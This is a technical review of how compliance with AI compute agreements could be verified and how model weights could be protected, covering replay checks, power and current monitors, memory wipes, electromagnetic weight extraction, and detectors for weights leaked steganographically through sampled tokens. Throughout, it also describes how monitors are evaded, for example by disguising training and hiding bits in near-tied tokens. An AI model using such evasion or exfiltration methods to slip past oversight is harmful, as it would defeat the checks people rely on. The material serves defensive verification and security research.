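Hidden inference can be far smaller. The influence campaign from the opening example needs five million tokens a day. At 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, the top speed mentioned earlier, the pod could generate them all in less than a second, and no accounting of chip time will be accurate to one second a day.

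Replay is better at exposing false declarations. If 1% of the declared replies are false, 299 random replays have a 95% chance of including at least one false reply. The same formula gave 299 racks for teardowns, but replay doesn't destroy any hardware. Cankaya wants records detailed enough to identify every forward pass (one run through the model's calculations) and the chip that performed it. He expects verifiers to screen millions of workloads a day even with sparse sampling, so the process has to be automatic.

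A prover can also overstate how long honest work takes. If a job needs 45 minutes and the prover claims it needs an hour, replay still gives the right result, and the prover gains 15 minutes for a hidden workload. To detect this, the verifier must know how fast the job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. They also call for tests that detect code and data designed to fool a partial replay.

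### Can a power meter find the missing work?

Every operation uses energy, so readings from a meter outside the prover's control should put an upper limit on how much work the chips could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how tight that limit is. It assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran. Replay would have to confirm the second assumption.

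The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the numbers the chip multiplies, their format, where the chip stores them and the supply voltage, all of which the prover controls. The verifier has to allow for the most expensive honest run. A prover can run the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the difference on hidden work:

H ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × D + ΔE) / r_hidden

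H is the number of hidden operations and D is the number of declared ones. r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could use, and r_hidden is the least that a hidden one could use. ΔE is the uncertainty in the energy used by everything else, such as fans and idle chips.

Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. This limit is weaker than it seems, because hidden work can use 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia's A100 chip can perform twice as many operations per second with them as with 16-bit numbers.

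Using measurements on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues put the worst-case bound on hidden work at 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format, so a meter alone rules out very little. A real cheater might not reach that bound, but one schedule that kept total energy the same could still hide work worth at least 41% of capacity. The bound falls to 5.9% under the strictest conditions they consider, in which the verifier can replay the declared work at an observed clock speed and voltage.

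If these figures applied to the example pod, a prover could hide a run of 10²⁵ operations in about seven months at 41%, or about four years at 5.9%. A 5.9% limit would be useful against large training runs, but it would still leave far more of the pod than the influence campaign needs.

### Wiping the memory

A hidden model has to be stored somewhere, and the verifier can make the prover overwrite that storage. The prover fills all its memory with random numbers that the verifier chose. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time for each answer. A machine that kept a hidden model has no room for some of the numbers, so some of its answers will be wrong or late. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) traces the first software protocol for this to Perito and Tsudik in 2010.

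A rack has about 500 terabytes of storage, so a 70-gigabyte model takes up only 0.014% of it. About 21,000 random queries would give a 95% chance of hitting at least one number the prover had discarded. At one millisecond each, the queries would take 21 seconds, though the verifier also needs time to work out the correct answers.

Sending 500 terabytes of random numbers to a rack would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. The prover can instead generate the numbers itself, using a method from *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024). The verifier sends a short seed, and the prover computes each number by hashing several earlier ones. A cheater could discard a number and recompute it when asked, so the method keeps only numbers that take too long to recompute.

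The engineering company Amodo Design has run initial experiments with this method, as samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes*. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the program overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. The engineers then measured how fast an AI server with H200 GPUs could compute the numbers. Its processor computed 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, fewer than the minimum of 65,536 needed to recompute a discarded number.

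The speed of the wipe depends heavily on how the program divides the memory. Wiping 130 gigabytes as one block would have taken 61 hours, because the machine would have had to compute more than 2,000 numbers for each one it kept. Smaller blocks need much less extra computation. The measurements, scaled up, suggest that wiping one server of a GB200 rack would take 43 minutes, but nobody has yet done this.

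Disks are much slower. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second slowed down after about 12 gigabytes and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk could take more than 24 hours, unless its drives can be filled in parallel.

All the memory in a pod has to be wiped at the same time, or the prover could move the model from one machine to another. At the earlier estimate of $2,200 per idle rack per day, a monthly 24-hour wipe would cost a site of 100,000 GPUs about $37 million a year, while a monthly 43-minute wipe would cost about $1.1 million. Keeping the disks outside the pod, which Amodo is considering, could therefore save a lot of money, as long as the verifier monitors the link to them.

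Until 2019, all software protocols for erasing memory assumed that the machine could get no outside help during the test. A small leak does little harm here because each number is 32 bytes long. At 1 kbit/s, an accomplice would need a quarter of a second to send one, about 250 times the time limit.

Memory that the program cannot wipe is a bigger worry. The operating system and drivers have to stay in memory while it runs, and samdorey expects them to take up less than one gigabyte. If that figure is per server, and a rack has 18 servers with four GPUs each, the pod could keep up to 144 gigabytes. A prover could store a 70-gigabyte model there in half-gigabyte pieces and reassemble it afterwards. The verifier would have to shrink the unwiped memory or find another way to check it. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

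An erased model is hard to bring back. If the prover hid the 70-billion-parameter model in customers' requests and sent it at one hundredth of the pod's normal rate of incoming text, the model would take about 500 days to arrive. A 1 kbit/s leak would take far longer. Monthly wipes would interrupt both transfers.

Between wipes, the verifier could in principle query random memory locations while the declared model runs and compare the results with the expected contents. Cankaya mentions this "memory pinging" as an optional addition to the taps. It would be harder than testing a full wipe, because a chatbot's working memory changes with every conversation.

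Wipes and queries do not stop the prover from misusing the declared model, because that model is supposed to be on the pod. Cankaya considers secretly using an approved model for a forbidden purpose to be the hardest violation to detect. The influence campaign could be run this way if the declared model is good enough at writing posts.

### Recognising training from the current

Training and inference draw current in different patterns. Both run data forwards through the model, but training also works backwards to calculate corrections and then updates the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly.

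Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether an outside observer could recognise these patterns. They clamped a current probe around the supply wires of one Nvidia H200. In their scheme, the verifier would own the probe and the operator would control everything the GPU runs. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work at 10 million samples per second: 170 of inference, 510 of three kinds of training and 250 of work unrelated to AI. The AI recordings covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

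The classifier first detects whether a recording shows AI work, then whether that work is training or inference. It uses 30 features, mostly the share of power at different frequencies, and none depends on the absolute strength of the signal. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

They then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, with four disguises that changed its pace, broke it up or mixed it with real inference. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, so the disguise was always new to it. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the other, a lighter form of training that changes few of the model's parameters, 48% to 88% of the time.

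Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip raised detection of the lighter training to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold so that it caused no new false alarms on their undisguised recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule did cause some new false alarms. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% for the four models whose slowdowns they list.

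Almost all the useful signal lay below 20 kHz, and a much slower sensor, taking 38,000 samples per second, was still about 95% accurate. A signal at such low frequencies can be read with a cheaper sensor, but it would also be hidden by the noise or power buffer needed to block hidden signals on the power cables, so the probe would have to sit between that equipment and the GPU.

### Readings from the chip itself

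GPUs already report their power draw, temperature, memory use and similar figures. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these readings once a second in 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It also worked well on GPU models it had not been trained on. Gargiulo and Kulp could not test this because they used only one card.

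Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. Detection was lowest, at 43% to 87%, for disguises that were designed with full knowledge of an earlier classifier and that the retrained classifier had not seen in training. Disguised training spread over several GPUs was easier to detect, at 99.6% or more, because the chips also had to exchange data. These tests used single servers with up to eight GPUs.

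With this method, the operator's own software delivers the readings, so the operator could invent them or replay a recording made when no hidden workload was running. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the chips have tamper-resistant hardware that signs the readings and protects them on their way to the verifier. An external probe avoids this problem but needs physical access to each GPU and probably constant guarding.

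False alarms would also be a problem. The classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of non-training work as training. At that rate, if it judged each of the pod's 576 GPUs every 30 seconds, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms a day.

### Comparing the current with declared work

A verifier can instead record the GPU's supply current during the declared work and raise an alarm when the current no longer matches. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The reference recordings covered the GPU while it was idle and while it ran a small model (168 million parameters) that processed prompts and generated text. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings had covered only prompt processing.

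The monitor was built without any examples of training, but it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, it would raise about 1,600 false alarms a day on a pod of 576 GPUs, although a single event is weak evidence for a rate.

The method depends on accurate reference recordings, which the verifier has to make on the prover's own hardware. If a recording leaves out a declared activity, the monitor raises an alarm almost every time that activity runs, so the mistake is usually obvious. But if the prover secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can fail without anyone noticing. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one hidden run completely and caused no extra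 alarms on declared work.

Kimpson suggests that the verifier witness the recordings and later test the monitor with work that should trigger it. The test work has to closely resemble the declared work. In the example with 90 seconds of training, the monitor still caught undisguised training more than 99% of the time, so a test with undisguised training would not have revealed the problem.

Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The version trained only on undisguised work missed one of three hidden runs entirely. The version also trained on disguised work caught all three, but labelled every recording of declared prompt reading as training. The equipment and model differed from those in the original study, so the result mainly shows that a verifier can't assume a classifier will work on a new set-up.

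### From one GPU to a data centre

None of these studies tested whether a sensor can detect one inference model hidden behind another, as in the opening example. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier would label both as inference. Kimpson's monitor might detect a different model, since it flags anything unlike the declared work, but two models of similar size and design could draw very similar currents. Extra requests to the declared model would probably look exactly like declared work.

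No one has tested these methods on a real cluster either. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole facility. When many GPUs train one model, they alternate between calculating and exchanging data about once a second, and the facility's power draw rises and falls with them. The simulated detector tracks this rhythm as it drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate.

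The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small experiments, this disguise also forced the operator to use 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. The detector only recognises a rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

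### What the sensors learn about the prover

A sensor that can tell what a chip is doing may also collect the prover's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical signals to recover a neural network's design and even its weights. Rahman and Tajdari argue that their readings protect privacy because the readings contain no weights, training data or code. This argument is more convincing for nine readings a second than for a probe that takes 10 million samples.

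The verifier could therefore use the slowest sensor that is accurate enough. Gargiulo and Kulp lost about two percentage points of accuracy when they cut the sampling rate 256-fold, and a facility meter needs two readings a second to look for large training runs. Slower sensors would reveal less, but nobody has measured how much a verifier could still learn from them.

The recordings could also stay on the prover's site, and the verifier would receive only their hashes, as with the network taps. The sealed computers would then analyse the recordings and report only whether they match the declaration. Kimpson's method would still require reference recordings of everything the prover runs, including unreleased models.

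## What does this mean for protecting model weights?

Most of the equipment described so far would also make a model harder to steal, even without an agreement. How much it helps depends on the thief. An outsider who listens to a data centre's emissions controls nothing inside it, so they can use only what leaks by accident. An intruder or disloyal employee controls some of the software and can send the weights out deliberately, but the owner still controls the building and wants to stop the leak. If the owner has let a verifier install equipment, the verifier may be the thief, and the owner cannot be sure what that equipment does.

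Fast detection matters more for protecting weights than for verifying an agreement. A verifier who finds evidence of a hidden workload six months later can still act on it, and that prospect deters a cautious government. But once a model has been copied, its owner cannot get it back, so alarms have to trigger a response before the transfer is complete.

### Listening from outside

A listener can learn a model's architecture much more easily than its weights. The architecture is the number, type and width of the network's layers, which can be described on a page, while the weights are billions of separate numbers. Each layer also produces its own pattern of chip activity, whereas changing a single weight barely alters the signal.

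*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) showed that a GPU's magnetic emissions follow the steps of the network it is running closely enough to reveal details of the network's structure. Other researchers later recovered the architecture of image-recognition networks from farther away.

Recovering weights takes far more work. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) ran a network on known inputs and recorded the chip's emissions. For each possible value of a weight, they predicted how many bits in the chip's registers would flip during the calculation. The value whose predictions best matched the recordings was probably the right one.

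The researchers first held a probe directly above the bare chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer. They recovered all 288 weights, at 8 bits each, from the first layer of a two-layer image network. This typically took 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, compared with millions in an earlier attack. They chose the inputs so that each result depended on a single unknown weight. A 70-billion-parameter model has over 240 million times as many weights as that layer.

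Horvath and colleagues then recorded the electromagnetic emissions of an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, while it ran a language model with about a billion parameters. The antenna was 100 centimetres away, behind glass. They targeted one weight in each of three matrices and assumed that the attacker already knew the seven other weights in the same calculation, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. The recordings also showed how many tokens the model had generated.

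Without the seven known weights, the attacker might have to search up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) combinations for each weight. The attacker would also need to hold part of the calculation constant, which is hard with a language model because it converts each token into a fixed set of numbers. Horvath and colleagues call the attack from a distance "not yet practical".

The risk is greater when only a small part of the model is secret. Many companies adapt an open model by training a small set of extra weights, and a thief who already has the open model needs to steal only those weights. Even then, the thief would have to recover far more than the single weight that came first in the test at 100 centimetres.

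Metal shielding would stop the leak from being picked up at a distance, according to Horvath and colleagues, so the sheet-steel enclosure around a pod should protect the owner too. Power filters should likewise help against someone who measures the signal on the mains. Blocking the signal is easier here than under an agreement because no program inside is trying to strengthen it. Guards and locks are needed to keep out anyone who could hold a probe to a chip.

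### How capable is the thief?

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) grades defences by the attackers they should stop. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise its five security levels:

| Level | Attackers the defence should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort |
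| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions |

Physical side channels probably matter most against the most capable attackers on this scale. A criminal group will usually find it easier to use a stolen password than to pick up signals with an antenna. An intelligence agency has the resources for both, and could also plant a transmitter in a server before delivery.

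Cankaya assumes the prover is also a state with the world's most advanced offensive cyber capabilities. A pod that could contain such a prover should therefore work at least as well against a foreign agency that doesn't own the building. The owner can also take apart its own servers without negotiating access. But sampling works no better for the owner than for a verifier, and a single planted fibre could still leak the whole model.

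A data centre that serves customers has to send out the model's answers, so its owner can't isolate the model completely, as they could if nobody needed to use it.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. In one common method, the server adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a server that repeats the calculation with the same seed should pick the same tokens.

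A compromised server can ignore the seed and use steganography. When several tokens are plausible, it picks the one that encodes the next few bits of the weights.

Rinberg and colleagues propose to detect this by replaying requests. A trusted machine logs every request, answer and seed, and another machine reruns a random sample of the requests. Replay takes less time than the original run because the answer is already known, so the model can process all its tokens in one pass.

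Even an honest server sometimes fails the comparison, because GPUs round their results slightly differently from run to run. If two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can decide which one the server picks. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely an honest server would be to pick each token, and flag the unlikely ones. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues developed the scoring method alongside this work in *DiFR* (2025), so that customers could check that a provider runs the model correctly.

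Tokens that pass the check can still carry a message. If two tokens would pass at some position, the sender can convey one bit by choosing between them. Rinberg and colleagues added up these choices for answers to 500 real prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, they estimated that a server could leak less than 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send, with a false-positive rate below 1%. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends a terabyte of answers a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

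A large site produces far more than a terabyte of answers a day. The earlier worst case from Cankaya and colleagues, 40 megabits per second, assumes 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 bit = 40 Mbit/s

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ (4 × 10⁷ bits per second) = 200,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 days

The 0.1 bit per token is close to 0.5% of a token's 17-bit maximum. At that leak per token, the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would get out in under four hours. Even one pod of 576 GPUs could send 115 kbit/s this way, over 20 times a 5 kbit/s limit on its side channels. Steel walls and power filters therefore do little to protect the weights as long as answers can leak data at this rate.

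These figures assume that the thief controls every server. An intruder on a single server with eight GPUs could send 1.6 kbit/s, and would need almost 160 years to send a terabyte. Rinberg and colleagues warn of a thief who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a different part of the model from each. At the same rate per server, that thief would need about six days. Limiting how many servers one intruder can reach may therefore protect a model as much as improving the replay check.

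Their scheme also assumes that the thief cannot use side channels, including timing and power. The physical defences and the gateway on the data link would help make that assumption true.

### When should the alarm go off?

Rinberg and colleagues score tokens individually and let each operator decide how many suspicious tokens justify an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tests the simplest rule, which is to raise an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious class.

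On all four models tested, the rule missed every attack by a server that did not know the seed and raised a false alarm on every honest stream of 250 answers used for comparison. A token counts as most suspicious only if it is both unlikely under the seed and outside the model's top choices. The attacker always picked from the top choices, whereas rounding errors in the honest streams occasionally produced a token from further down. This result doesn't refute the 0.5% figure, which measures what could pass the check, but that limit is of little use if the rule enforcing it constantly raises false alarms.

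Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose to collect evidence over many answers instead. Their monitor starts with a score of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by a number above 1 if the answer contains more serious mismatches than honest traffic normally would, and by a number below 1 if it doesn't. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. If future honest traffic resembles the traffic used for calibration, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

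The monitor caught every attack by servers without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. These attacks sent 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch, because it can send bits only where two tokens are almost tied, so that the mismatches look like an honest server's rounding differences. On the model Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught such an attack at 0.026 bits per token after about 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught one at 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers, because honest servers running that model produced more frequent and more varied mismatches.

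At 0.030 bits per token, the 200,000-GPU site would still leak a terabyte in under eight days if the monitor never caught the attack, though a longer test might have caught it. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that slow leaks may be too slow to steal a large model but still let small secrets out. At this rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 8,400 tokens, or a few dozen answers.

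The thief can also pose as a customer and choose prompts that produce many near-ties, so the monitored traffic would no longer resemble the honest traffic used to calibrate the monitor.

### Exact replay

Both methods have to tolerate mismatches because they treat rounding as noise. Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that most of this rounding is predictable. A computer rounds after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests the GPU processes together (the batch size). A verifier who knows all three can repeat the calculation exactly.

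According to Cankaya, the operator has to record:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the number format in use
- how the operator splits the model across GPUs
- all software versions, including any custom code
- the batch size at every step

If one step both reads prompts and generates text, the record must also include each request's stage and length. When Cankaya held these conditions fixed on Nvidia GPUs, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different cards of the same GPU model.

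The exceptions involved atomic operations, which let many parts of a chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish, so the order changes unpredictably between runs. Cankaya found these operations only in the code for some models with compressed weights. One of these models, Qwen 3 8B, gave identical results after a change to a software setting.

A verifier doesn't need the same GPU to replay a workload. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia GPU models. In one test of a model's attention layers, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. Most frontier models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and the emulator does not yet cover these. Repeated GPU runs of several such models agreed exactly, so replay on matching hardware should work for them. Cankaya did not test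 training, where atomic operations are more common, or chips from other manufacturers.

With exact replay, a single wrong token is evidence of a fault or a false record, so the owner needs far fewer samples. Cankaya estimates that 3,200 replays would have a 96% chance of catching a server that falsifies one answer in 1,000. If the site of 200,000 GPUs replays 3,200 random answers a day, the chance of catching a theft depends only on its size. Even at the maximum of 17 bits per token, a terabyte takes up about 1.4% of a day's tokens:

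0.0136 × 3,200 ≈ 44 replays of falsified answers

The thief gains nothing by spreading the same number of false answers over a year, because the verifier would keep replaying answers throughout that year. Hiding the bits in plausible text takes more tokens, which raises the number of hits. Stealing the 70-billion-parameter model would produce about three hits, with a 95% chance of at least one. But if honest answers often contain mismatches, as 41% to 87% did in tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, a few hits would not prove theft.

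The owner still has to stop a leak before the transfer finishes. An unchecked site could send a terabyte in about 20 minutes if every token carried 17 bits, though the text would be gibberish. At one bit per token, the transfer would take between five and six hours. An owner who replays a sample every 27 seconds and stops the servers at the first mismatch should be fast enough. The verifier of an agreement might not ask for the data until weeks later, which would be too late to save the weights.

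### What exact replay leaves open

Cankaya's list covers rounding but not sampling, so the log must also record the seed and settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. The compromised server must not choose the seed, because it could try seeds until a correctly generated answer happened to encode the next few bits it wanted to leak, and the replay would match. The trusted machine that logs the requests could supply the seed.

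The batch size gives the server a similar choice. A compromised server could pick a batch size that tips a near-tie toward a chosen output, then report that size truthfully. This weakness is inferred from how the method works, and nobody seems to have measured it. Sending data this way should be slow, since near-ties are uncommon and one batch size applies to every request in the batch.

Software that gives the same result at any batch size would remove the choice. *Vosti* (2026) describes such a system, with machine-checked proofs that batching and scheduling do not change the order of the calculations. Cankaya cites an earlier version that reduced the server's speed by about 20%, and a newer one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek says its version slows the server very little.

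An owner who worries only about theft would prefer software whose results don't depend on the batch size, but that dependence could help a treaty verifier. If the batch size affects the rounding, a prover who slips an undeclared request into a batch may leave a trace in the other answers. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement might require software that behaves this way.

Exact replay also does not stop a rival from asking a model many questions and training a copy on the replies, because each reply is genuine and will pass the check. Owners need other defenses, such as limiting how much each customer can ask.

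### The room where the evidence is checked

The sealed room where the verifier's machines replay the prover's work has to leak far less than the main cluster. Cankaya worries about leaks there of single-digit bits rather than kilobits per second, because a cheating verifier needs to smuggle out much less data than a cheating prover.

A prover who cheats in the main cluster wants to send out a lot of data, such as a model's weights or a steady supply of its answers. A much smaller leak from the sealed room could do harm, because the room holds weights, customer data and training data in readable form, on programmable machines that the verifier controls. A malicious program could search all this data and send out only its conclusion. One bit is enough to report whether a rival has trained a model for a particular weapon. A 256-bit key could unlock an encrypted copy of the weights that a spy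 had obtained elsewhere. The key would leak in less than nine months at one bit a day, or in about a quarter of a second at 1 kbit/s.

A few bits reveal almost nothing about the weights, so the strict limit mainly protects other secrets. But a kilobit limit would not be safe for the weights either, because a verifier could leave its machines in the room for years and the leaks would add up.

Cankaya's design gives the prover, the verifier and a third party one small cluster each, built from different hardware and software. All three clusters receive the same data, and nothing leaves unless their results agree. The result is as short as possible, for example only the hashes that the verifier asked about. The verifier's questions arrive over a one-way link, which has only a laser at the sending end and only a receiver at the other. The prover's equipment re-times the result on its way out,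 as it does with the taps' hashes.

The room might need only three racks, which makes expensive shielding with a loss of 100 dB much more practical than it would be for 174 pods. No customers are waiting for quick replies from the room, so it can also hold back its results and release them on a fixed schedule.

The agreed limit on faults matters here because a malicious machine could still send a message by faking failures. If it deliberately gives a wrong result, the three clusters disagree and no result comes out, which the verifier can see. Cankaya counts this as one bit per event, but the timing of the faults can carry more. If the room completes one check a day and the two sides tolerate ten faults a year, there are about 10¹⁹ ways to place those faults, enough to encode about 63 bits. The limit on faults therefore has to be much lower than the number of bits the prover is willing to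 lose.

### Sensors and jammers among the servers

The verifier's equipment in the main cluster needs similar care. The radio sensors are harder to trust than the taps because they sit close to the racks, where a spy would also want an antenna. Horvath and colleagues got better results at 25 centimetres than at 100, even with half as many recordings at the shorter distance. Cankaya's rule limits what a sensor can pass on by allowing it to report only an alarm, but false alarms could still carry a message, as faked faults could.

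The jammers may be the hardest devices for the prover to accept. Each is a transmitter whose output looks random to anyone without the verifier's secret seed, so a dishonest verifier could hide stolen data in the noise. The prover can check that a jammer has no data cable, but a hidden receiver inside it could still pick up the servers' emissions. The steel enclosure would, however, weaken the jammer's signal outside.

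The prover could also record the noise and compare it with the seed, but the verifier cannot safely give the prover the seed, even afterwards. A hidden receiver that had stored its own recordings could then subtract the noise and read any messages underneath. Instead, the two sides could compare the recording with the seed in the sealed room, where their machines would report only whether the noise matched.
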